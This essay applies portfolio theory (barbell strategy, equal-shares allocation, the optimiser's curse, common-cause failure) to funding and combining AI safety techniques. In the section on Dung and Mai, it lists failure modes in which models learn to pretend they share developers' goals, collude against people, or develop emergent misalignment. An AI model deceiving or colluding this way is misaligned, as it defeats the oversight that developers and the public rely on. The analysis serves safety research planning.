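The safe end of a barbell in AI safety is more like insurance than bonds. A couple with young children and few savings buy life insurance because it pays out in the situation they fear most, even though the policy will probably never pay. Similarly, a plan for quickly shutting down a dangerous model is worthless if nothing goes wrong but may be very valuable if something does. A funder choosing projects for the safe end should therefore focus more on which disaster each project guards against than on whether it is certain to produce something.

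### When safety work makes a later failure worse

Baseline work might also increase the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, a safety measure that prevents small failures may let developers keep building until the first serious failure involves a much more powerful system.

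Cappelen and colleagues assume that a failure is certain, that the expected harm is greater if AI is more powerful when it first fails, and that safety measures raise its expected power at that point. They also assume that nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. If all four premises hold, people should not provide safety measures.

A simple model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance each year of a first serious failure. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by half every year. A safety measure cuts the yearly chance to 40 percent. If the danger lasts until there is a failure, the expected damage is:

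without the measure: 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 1.5) = 2
with the measure: 0.4/(1 − 0.6 × 1.5) = 4

The safety measure doubles the expected damage. But the result changes if the danger ends after some years, either because researchers solve the problem or because governments stop the dangerous work.

| How long the danger lasts | Expected damage without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.16 | 1.08 |
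| 4 years | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| 5 years | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| Until there is a failure | 2.00 | 4.00 |

In this model, the safety measure helps if the danger ends within three years and does harm if it lasts longer than about four. Baseline work that delays a failure is therefore worth much more if people use the extra time to find a lasting solution. This is a reason to fund both ends of the barbell together, because the baseline can give the long shots time to succeed, and a successful long shot could end the danger.

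Cappelen and colleagues think a lasting solution is unlikely. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and perfect safety requires precision that causing damage does not. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye a tenth as large can be more than ten times as hard. They argue that even if AI helped people make it safe, safety and danger would fluctuate, and a brief period in which danger exceeded safety could be enough for a disaster.

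Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. It doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because that doesn't make them more dangerous. Nor does it clearly count against measures that also reduce the damage when a failure happens, like handles on a rock face that a falling climber can grab. In AI, such measures include limiting what a system can access and keeping the means to shut it down. If there is a maximum possible level of damage, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it, because after that a later failure is no worse. They also present their conclusion as a puzzle, and want people who favour safety work to explain which premise they reject.

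Someone who thinks failure is avoidable can reject the first premise, but someone who thinks it is nearly certain should prefer baseline work that limits damage or helps people learn from small failures over work that only makes failures rarer. By this standard, incident reporting looks better than tests that mainly reassure customers. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that companies may learn too slowly to keep up with more powerful systems, which is also a reason to make reporting fast and compulsory.

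### Long shots that cost more than their budget

The buyer of a financial option can lose no more than its price. A safety grant can do harm far beyond the money spent if the research makes AI more capable. Suppose a $1 million grant for a new AI design has a 1 percent chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a 10 percent chance of speeding up AI enough to raise it by 1 point. The expected benefit is 0.05 points and the expected harm is 0.1, so the grant makes catastrophe more likely on balance, even though it costs little. Its payoff is not convex because the possible loss is as open-ended as the possible gain.

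A companion piece to the 2022 post on diversification examined this problem. It plotted how well image-recognition models spot unusual inputs, which is a safety property, against how accurately they recognise ordinary images. More accurate models tended to be better at spotting unusual inputs, so researchers could seem to make progress on safety just by building stronger models. On this trend, even a perfectly accurate model would score only about 88 on spotting unusual inputs, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The piece recommended that safety researchers measure how much each method improves general ability as well as safety. It also argued that many useful areas carry little of this risk. For example, hardly any research on defending models against inputs designed to fool them had made the models more accurate.

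New AI designs are probably the most dangerous kind of long shot in this respect, because nobody will adopt a safer design that performs badly, so researchers have to make it more capable. Theoretical work is usually less dangerous, though a good theory of how AI systems learn could also help people build stronger ones.

### The middle may be where the best work is

Suppose $10 million of baseline work is certain to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The same money spent on long shots has a 1 percent chance of cutting it by 20 points, an average of 0.2. A moderately risky agenda with the same budget has a 30 percent chance of cutting it by 2 points, an average of 0.6. Any barbell split between baseline work and long shots therefore achieves only a third as much on average as the moderately risky agenda. The barbell would do at least as well only if the agenda's real chance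 of success were 10 percent or less.

Taleb avoids medium-risk investments because people may have misjudged their risk. Funders may well be overoptimistic about an agenda, but a failed grant usually costs only the money. Estimates for the other options could also be wrong, and a 1 percent chance of success is even harder to estimate than a 30 percent chance.

His warning applies better to how developers use the results. Suppose a company releases a powerful AI system because it passed a test that catches 95 percent of dangerous systems. The company is in much the same position as Long-Term Capital Management, which took on more risk because its models estimated that the risk was small. If the test catches only 70 percent, the chance of missing a dangerous system is six times higher than the company thinks, and the loss could be unlimited. Funders can pay for moderately reliable safety techniques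 while developers avoid using any one of them to justify releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Cap the downside first

Taleb also gives a personal version of the barbell. In *Antifragile*, he rules out smoking, motorcycles and flying with an amateur pilot who has no co-pilot. Outside a short list like this, he feels free to take all kinds of personal and professional risks. This version suits AI safety better than the 90/10 portfolio because its safe end is a set of prohibitions, which doesn't require finding a riskless asset.

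A safety funder could do the same by refusing any project likely to make AI systems generally more capable, and by requiring grantees to protect dangerous results. Developers could rule out releases that would cause a catastrophe if a single safeguard failed. These rules won't remove existing danger, but they can stop safety work from adding to it. Among the remaining projects, a failed long shot costs little more than its budget, which makes small bets with large possible gains attractive. Moderately risky agendas can still compete for money on their marginal returns.

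The long shots also have to be genuinely risky. The Good Science Project argues in *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* that most investments in such a programme should fail. Funders often claim to take risks without doing so. According to *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today*, the European Research Council said that most of its projects were high-risk, but reported in 2018 that 79 percent had produced a breakthrough or a major advance.

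A safety funder whose long shots nearly all succeed is probably choosing projects that other funders would have supported anyway. Farnam Street lists Taleb's rule of thumb for dividing money among bets with convex payoffs as "1/N", meaning each bet gets the same share.

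## Estimation error and the case for equal shares

Equal weighting, also called the 1/N rule, long predates Taleb. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of a well-known finance paper, opens with Rabbi Issac bar Aha's advice, from about the fourth century, to keep a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

Markowitz's mean-variance method often fails to beat equal shares on real data, even though equal shares ignores everything an investor knows about the options. The losses from errors in the estimated returns, variances and correlations can exceed the method's gains. People who rank research agendas also rely on uncertain estimates, so a funder might do better to divide the money equally than to rank the agendas.

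### How optimisers magnify errors

An optimiser is a procedure, usually a computer program, that finds the portfolio that would be best if its inputs were exactly right. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main problem with optimisers is that they tend to maximise the effects of errors in those inputs. An asset looks most attractive when the investor has overestimated its return, so the optimiser gives it too large a share. Michaud warned that the resulting portfolio can be worse than equal shares, though he still valued optimisers for using information efficiently and fitting portfolios to a client's constraints.

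DeMiguel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two assets that both have an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return as 9 percent, the optimiser puts 635 percent of the money into the first asset and −535 percent into the second. (A negative holding means short selling, or selling borrowed shares.) The true expected return of this portfolio is still 8 percent, but its standard deviation is about 26 percent instead of 20.

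The recommendation is so extreme because the assets are nearly interchangeable, which makes even a small difference in return look like a chance to profit at little risk. At a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake would move the shares only to 59 and 41 percent. Banning short selling also limits the damage, because the investor would then put everything into the first asset, with a standard deviation almost the same as the best portfolio's.

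A safety funder can't hold a negative amount of interpretability research, so the most extreme errors in finance have no counterpart in safety. Michaud's phrase "error maximization" is disputed even among investors. Kritzman, another finance researcher, called it hype in a 2006 article, and Michaud (2019), by then the head of an investment firm, was still defending it in a comment on that article.

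### Fourteen methods against 1/N

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising methods with equal shares on seven datasets of monthly returns. The methods included Markowitz's own, several designed to correct for estimation error, and some that banned short selling. The data covered American sectors and industries, national stock markets, and portfolios of companies grouped by characteristics such as size.

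In the main tests, the researchers estimated each method's inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. They used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the riskless return that an investor would accept in place of the strategy. Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the investor has to trade each month.

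None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal shares on any of the three measures. The draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Markowitz's method, with hindsight | Equal shares | Markowitz's method, using past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| National stock markets | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
| American companies grouped by characteristics | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

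The first column, which uses returns that an investor could not have known in advance, shows that the best portfolios were much better than equal shares. Estimation error eliminated this advantage. In the national dataset, the recommended holding of one share index swung by more than 80,000 percent of the investor's wealth in each direction.

Methods that ignored estimates of expected returns did better. Among the practical methods, equal shares ranked first on the certainty-equivalent return, and the method that ranked first on the Sharpe ratio used only variances and correlations and gave every asset at least half of an equal share.

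DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's method needs. If an investor knows the variances and correlations but has to estimate the expected returns of N assets from M months of data, the method beats equal shares on average when:

M > N / (S² − E²)

S is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio, and E is the Sharpe ratio of equal shares. The method gains more when S is much higher than E, but it has to estimate another return for each asset added. With figures based on the American stock market, S is 0.15 and E is 0.12. For 25 assets, the investor needs 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months of data. For 50 assets, the investor needs about 6,170 months, which is more than 500 years.

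This has become a popular story about the power of simple rules, in which investors must wait until the year 2500 to switch to Markowitz's method. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, traces the story to its academic sources and finds it less simple there. One reason is that the amount of data needed depends heavily on how well equal shares already perform. If S is 0.40 and E is 0.20, 25 assets require only about 210 months. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark that any more sophisticated method should beat, not as a recommended strategy.

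### Better inputs and mixed rules

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the estimates rather than the optimisers. An investor who assumes that the next month will resemble the past five or ten years will often expect implausible returns, such as a long-run loss on stocks. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when the estimates came from longer periods. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated the case and complained that critics love to dismiss the search for an optimal portfolio as quixotic.

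Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, 2019) used mathematics, simulations and real data to find that investors with modest forecasting ability could benefit substantially from Markowitz's method. For these investors, a larger number of assets became an advantage because it gave them more opportunities to use their skill.

Other researchers doubted that 1/N was so easy to beat. Li warned that results from a few datasets can reflect the choice of data, and so compared 1/N with 13 supposedly better rules across many datasets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study by DeMiguel and colleagues with several changes, none of which systematically beat equal shares.

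Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, combined the two approaches. Equal shares are biased, because they usually differ from the best portfolio, but they never change in response to noise. An optimised portfolio has roughly the opposite faults, since it may be right on average but varies a great deal with the data. Tu and Zhou gave a weight d to the optimised portfolio and 1 − d to equal shares. If the two portfolios' errors cost B and V respectively, the mixture's expected loss is:

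(1 − d)²B + d²V

The mixture's loss is smallest when d = B/(B + V). If the two errors are equally large (B = V), the best mixture is half and half, and its loss is half that of either portfolio alone.

They tested this with simulated returns on 25 assets over 120 months. Equal shares earned a risk-adjusted return of 3.85 percent. Four optimising methods gave these results, each alone and then mixed with equal shares:

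| Optimising method | Alone | Mixed with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | −81.09% | 3.84% |
| Jorion | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.78% | 1.86% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61% | 5.09% |

Every method improved when mixed, and two of the mixtures clearly beat equal shares. The investor has to estimate d, but this is one number instead of dozens. Yuan and Zhou's *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* likewise found that mixing could beat equal shares when there were few assets. It also proved that the usual estimated strategies fall short of the best possible Sharpe ratio when there are many assets and little data.

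### Equal shares for a pessimist

An investor might also choose equal shares because no probability model seems trustworthy. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, considered investors who prepare for the worst of the models close to their best estimate. As the range of models widens, the best portfolio moves towards equal shares. In the preprint, they also showed this numerically with real market data.

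A simplified version shows why. Suppose two assets have estimated returns of 6 and 4 percent, and the investor fears that the estimates are wrong by a combined distance of up to R percentage points (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors). The worst case for a portfolio with shares w₁ and w₂ is then:

6w₁ + 4w₂ − R√(w₁² + w₂²)

The square root is smallest when the shares are equal, because a concentrated portfolio is more exposed to an error about one asset. Without short selling, the portfolios with the best worst case are:

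| Largest error feared (R) | Best division |
|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 100 / 0 |
| 4 points | 69 / 31 |
| 10 points | 57 / 43 |
| 20 points | 54 / 46 |

The estimates differ by 2 points, and the shares become nearly equal only when the investor guards against errors several times that size. Even then, the investor is choosing the least bad worst case. If the investor guards against errors of 10 points, the best division still loses 2 percent in the worst case, so a pessimist would hold cash instead if it had a certain return of zero.

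*Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a forum post that applies the result to donations, treats doing nothing as one more option, which should get only 1/N of the money if it is just as ambiguous as the others. This works for donors who care about how the world turns out, because the future is uncertain whether or not they give. Donors who care only about the difference they make might keep all their money, because giving nothing is certain to make no difference.

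Carassus and Wiesel (2025), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation*, took up the same question for investors who maximise expected utility. A norm, like the square root above, measures the size of a set of portfolio weights. Among portfolios that invest all the money, equal shares have the smallest norm of this kind.

Pessimism favours equal shares only for some kinds of ignorance. It may not favour them when investors understand each asset well but don't know how the assets move together, a case that Pflug and Pohl (2017) single out in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*. A pessimist who knows each asset's chance of failure, but not the correlations, has to assume that the assets all fail at once. Spreading then gives no protection, so the pessimist should hold only the best asset.

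### The optimiser's curse

Estimation error affects any choice of the best-looking option, including the choice of a single agenda. Suppose a funder scores ten equally good agendas, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The agenda with the highest score is then the one with the highest error, and its score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above its true value. This overestimate, called the optimiser's curse, occurs even though none of the individual scores is biased.

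The more options are compared, the more the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value of the option chosen. The average excess is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 for thirty. A funder who reviews hundreds of proposals and backs the highest-rated should therefore expect them to fall short of their estimates, even if the reviewers are honest and careful.

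The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, measuring the gaps and disappointments in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
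| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper, which introduced the term, originally gave the disappointment for a gap of 1 as only 0.22. They corrected the figure after a consultant, Tim Nieman, found an error in their simulation.

The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards the average for options of its kind. If x is the score and m is that average, the adjusted estimate is:

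adjusted estimate = m + (1 − φ)(x − m), where φ = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and τ is the standard deviation of the true values. If the errors are as large as the real differences, φ is 0.5 and each score moves halfway to the average. With an average of 3, a score of 7 becomes 5. If the errors are twice as large as the real differences, φ is 0.8 and the score becomes 3.8.

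The formula assumes that errors and true values both follow bell curves, and it needs figures for m and τ. A funder can estimate these from the whole set of options, a method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler recommended this method, and a similar paper did so a year later. That paper attracted only three citations in about 20 years, as its co-author recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

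Shrinkage doesn't by itself justify spreading money. If the errors have the same standard deviation for every agenda, φ is the same too, so the gap between two agendas A and B becomes:

(1 − φ)(x_A − x_B)

The gap shrinks, but the ranking stays the same. If returns are linear, a risk-neutral funder should still give everything to the agenda with the highest score. At a gap of 0.4 in Smith and Winkler's table, this funder picks the best option only half the time. But the top score is more likely to belong to the best option than to the worst, so on average the choice still beats equal shares.

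The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose agendas are worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers give a familiar agenda a score of 5, with a standard error of 1, and an unfamiliar one a score of 7, with a standard error of 3. After shrinking each score toward the average, the familiar agenda is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and the unfamiliar one is worth 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4. The funder should then prefer the familiar agenda, unless funding the unfamiliar one would teach something that improves later choices. Shrinkage changes which agenda the funder should choose, but it isn't a reason to fund both.

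### What a wrong estimate costs

Equal shares can be the better choice when returns diminish. In the earlier example of two agendas with logarithmic returns, A has a 60 percent chance of being right and B has 40 percent. These are the true probabilities, so the best division is 60/40.

Call the true weights w and the shares of the budget s. The total good is the sum of w ln s, plus a constant that depends on the size of the budget. It is largest when each s equals its w, so the loss from any other division is:

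loss = sum of w ln w − sum of w ln s = sum of w ln(w/s)

For equal shares, the loss is:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020

A planner who misjudges the weights as 0.9 and 0.1, and divides the budget accordingly, loses much more:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311

Both losses can be expressed as equivalent budget cuts. Cutting the budget to a fraction c of its size lowers the total good by −ln c, because the weights add up to 1. Dividing the money equally is therefore as bad as losing 2 percent of the budget, while acting on the wrong estimate is as bad as losing 27 percent.

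The planner's mistake was large. A planner does better than equal shares if its estimate of A's weight is between 0.5 and about 0.69, so it can be wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction before equal shares do as well. Equal shares do well here only because the true weights are close together. If the true weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the loss from equal shares would be 0.368, more than the planner lost here by misjudging the weights.

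| Division between A and B | Loss if the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4 | Loss if they are 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (equal shares) | 0.020 | 0.368 |
| 90/10 | 0.311 | 0 |
| 70/30 (halfway between them) | 0.023 | 0.116 |
| 75/25 (the average of the true weights) | 0.054 | 0.072 |

Suppose the planner thinks the two columns are equally likely. The expected loss is then 0.194 for equal shares, 0.156 for the 90/10 split, 0.069 for the halfway split and 0.063 for the 75/25 split. The 75/25 split is the best possible division, because the total good is linear in each weight and so only the average weights matter. A planner who is unsure of the weights should therefore use their averages. Equal shares are best only if those averages are equal, which would mean the planner has no reason to favour either agenda.

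The size of the penalty also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With the more realistic curve ln(1 + a/k), where a larger k means that returns fall more slowly, the losses for a field with 100 researcher-years are:

| k, in researcher-years | Best division | Loss from equal shares | Loss from believing the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (plain logarithm) | 60 / 40 | 0.020 | 0.311 |
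| 50 | 70 / 30 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 100 / 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a planner who estimates 0.9 and 0.1 puts everyone on A. If k is 200, that is the right decision even though the estimates are wrong, and equal shares do worse. Equal shares protect well against overconfidence only when returns diminish quickly relative to the size of the field.

### Research agendas have no return series

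DeMiguel and colleagues worried that investors had 120 months of data when an optimiser needed 3,000 to beat equal shares. A safety funder has no such data, so by their formula the optimiser would never do better.

However, the formula compares equal shares with a method that learns only from past returns. Safety funders also use arguments, experiments on current models and expert opinion, so their question is closer to the one Allen and colleagues asked, which is whether they can forecast even a little. Investors have an advantage here too, because they soon find out whether a forecast was right, while a funder may never learn whether an agenda reduced the risk.

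Funders can still test their judgment by making predictions on smaller questions, such as whether a project will produce the tool it promises or whether a technique will still work on the next generation of models. Checking these predictions would give them some idea of φ. If the predictions were no better than chance, funders would have little reason to depart from equal shares among the proposals that passed a basic review.

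That review is essential. Equal shares do well with stocks partly because markets remove most of the obvious differences between them. Investors buy underpriced shares until the price rises. Research proposals face no such pressure, and some may be worthless. Suppose eight worthless agendas join A and B on the list. With plain logarithmic returns, giving each agenda a tenth of the budget produces a loss of 1.63, as bad as wasting 80 percent of the money. Funders who use 1/N still have to make estimates, because they have to decide what belongs on the list.

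Equal shares can also leave every agenda with too little to achieve anything, and a small donor who uses them ignores what others have already given.

The lesson from finance about turnover does carry over. In almost every test, the optimised portfolios required far more trading than equal shares. A funder that revised its estimates every year and followed them exactly would repeatedly start and close research groups, which is much more disruptive than trading stocks. Shrinkage makes allocations steadier because each new piece of evidence moves the estimates less.

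### Counting the agendas

The equal-shares rule also needs a value for N, the number of options, so its result depends on how someone has divided up the options. This is called partition dependence. DeMiguel and colleagues cite Benartzi and Thaler, who found that investors use the 1/N rule in practice, and Huberman and Jiang, who found that savers choose a few of the funds on offer and tend to split their contributions evenly among them. If a pension plan offers one stock fund and four bond funds, a saver who splits contributions evenly among all five has 20 percent in stocks. If it offers four stock funds and one bond fund, the same saver, with the same views, has 80 percent in stocks.

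Lists of research agendas are at least as arbitrary. Someone could count interpretability as one agenda, or split it into three by separating work on individual neurons, internal representations and detecting deception. If the other agendas are scalable oversight and theoretical research, equal shares give interpretability a third of the money when it counts as one agenda and three-fifths when it counts as three. A group could get more money from a funder who used equal shares by describing its work as two agendas.

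Suppose a list has ten agendas, eight of which assume that future AI systems will resemble present ones, while two assume they won't. Dividing the money equally among agendas puts 80 percent behind resemblance, while dividing it equally between the two assumptions puts 50 percent there. If the true chance of resemblance is 60 percent, and returns are logarithmic in the money behind each assumption, the first division loses 0.105 in expected return compared with the best split, and the second loses 0.020. If the true chance is 80 percent, the first loses nothing and the second loses 0.193. Each way of counting amounts to an estimate of how likely resemblance is, so neither is neutral.

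Grouping agendas by what would make them fail is better than giving each named agenda an equal share, because it at least makes the estimate explicit. A funder who splits the money evenly between the two groups has to defend even odds on their assumptions, and others can dispute those odds directly. The funder can then use equal shares within each group, where the differences are probably smaller and harder to judge. In the example, each of the eight similar agendas would get 6.25 percent, and each of the other two would get 25 percent.

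Funders can also try several reasonable ways of counting agendas. If an agenda gets about a tenth of the budget under all of them, its share doesn't depend much on the labels. If its share ranges from 10 to 25 percent, as it does for the two unusual agendas here, the funder needs to judge how likely those agendas' shared assumption is to be true, and equal shares can't replace that judgment.

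## When safety bets fail together

A funder who groups agendas by what would make them fail still has to work out how much a second group adds. That depends on how often the two groups would fail together.

### Two agendas at different correlations

Take two agendas that each have a chance p = 0.3 of working, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then:

chance that both work = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

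Adding the agendas' separate chances counts the cases where both work twice, so the chance that at least one works is:

0.6 − (0.09 + 0.21ρ) = 0.51 − 0.21ρ

| Correlation | Chance of success if either is enough | Chance of success if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 60% | 0% |
| 0 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The lowest possible correlation between these two agendas is −0.43, at which they never both work. At a correlation of 0.5, the second agenda has a 65 percent chance of working if the first works, but only a 15 percent chance if the first fails.

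The two chances in each row add up to 60 percent, so a higher correlation lowers the chance of success for a funder whose agendas are substitutes by as much as it raises the chance for a funder whose agendas are complements. In an earlier example, one agenda had a 40 percent chance with the whole budget, and two agendas had a 30 percent chance each with half the budget apiece. If those agendas are substitutes, splitting the budget is better only while the correlation is below about 0.52.

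Correlation between complements can still be dangerous, because it also makes it more likely that both fail. Suppose a training method fails 10 percent of the time, and so does the test that should reveal whether the training worked. If only the training fails, the test exposes the problem and the developer can hold the system back. If both fail, the developer releases an unsafe system believing it is safe. This happens 1 percent of the time if the failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time if the test fails exactly when the training does.

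### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Defence in depth relies on safeguards failing at different times. Its supporters often use the psychologist James Reason's image of slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked to what extent AI safety techniques would fail together.

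A developer who relies on one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time has a 1 percent chance of disaster. Suppose the developer instead uses ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, and disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, ten times worse than relying on the single better technique.

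Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques, three of which fine-tune an existing model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI, guided by written principles, to do some or all of the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

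The other four are more varied. They are debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Representation engineering finds the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can handle, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.

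A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a real chance of not working. Dung and Mai chose seven that could affect many techniques at once:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often because it makes their systems less capable.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
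- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In their ratings below, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

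| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
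| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Each rating rests on a short argument. For example, RLHF breaks down with very capable systems because people cannot reward true statements they can't identify. It is safe from collusion because only people evaluate the outputs. Debate is meant to work with systems smarter than the judge, but Dung and Mai doubt that it works no matter how much smarter the systems are, since a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans.

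They sort the techniques into three clusters. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap but share five failure modes, so a developer who uses all three gets much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failure modes, but competing companies are unlikely to pay for them. Debate and representation engineering have moderate costs and largely cover each other's weaknesses. Debate can expose a deceptive model, which representation engineering may miss because developers apply it after the model has learned its abilities. Representation engineering holds up against collusion, emergent misalignment, very capable systems and work that is hard to judge. Dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that affects both.

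Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining companies' current training methods with debate and representation engineering. They suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI, since governments are under less pressure to keep up with competitors. They also call for work on generalisation problems, which threaten six of the seven techniques.

Except for representation engineering, the safeguards that are easiest to combine are also the ones rated as failing together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are largely compatible with each other and with current training methods. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of training.

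### How much the ratings can bear

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It covers a sample of techniques and failure modes, and leaves out safety testing, monitoring and governance, which may fail in different ways. Some ratings also conflict with their text. They rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and looks much less attractive.

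The ratings also leave out how likely each failure mode is. Suppose two techniques share a failure mode that has a 20 percent chance of occurring. If it always defeats both, the chance that both fail is 20 percent. If it independently defeats each one half the time, that chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 percent. Both cases would look the same in the table.

Failure modes can also occur together. A model capable of deceiving its developers early in training is probably better at colluding with other models too. Representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception, and debate is vulnerable to collusion, so both methods in the recommended pair could fail in the same system.

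Cost also works differently from the other six failure modes. When a developer combines two techniques, one can catch a deceptive model that the other misses, but the developer has to pay for both. According to the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI together would cover every failure mode. The combination would still cost at least as much as Scientist AI alone, and nobody would benefit from it if no company built it.

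### How nuclear engineers count shared failures

Engineers who design nuclear power plants have dealt with this problem for decades. A flood or a maintenance mistake can disable several backup pumps at once, which they call a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reported that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage in most recent assessments at the time.

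A simple model divides each layer's failures into two kinds. A share β has a common cause that disables every layer, and the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability p, then:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures share a cause:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107, or 1.07 percent

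If the failures were independent, the chance of every layer failing together would be 0.1 percent, so a small shared cause makes disaster more than ten times as likely, and adding more layers barely reduces that risk.

| Layers | All failures independent | A tenth share a cause | Half share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
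| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

Once there are three layers, reducing the fraction of failures that share a cause lowers the chance that every layer fails far more than adding another layer does. Cutting that fraction from a tenth to a twentieth would lower the chance from 1.07 to 0.59 percent. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind, with the fraction still at a tenth, would lower it only to 1.01 percent.

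The IAEA suggested 0.1 as a presumably conservative first estimate of β, which engineers could use to decide which parts of a plant needed closer study. There is no evidence that this value would be conservative for AI safety. It applies to hardware such as pumps and valves, which have records of past failures, while several AI techniques act on the same model and rely on the same kind of training.

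Another piece of IAEA advice applies more easily to AI safety. Engineers usually treat components of completely different designs as having no common-cause failures, but the agency warned them to check for identical parts inside. A safety team could likewise check whether two techniques depend on the same dataset, AI judge or raters.

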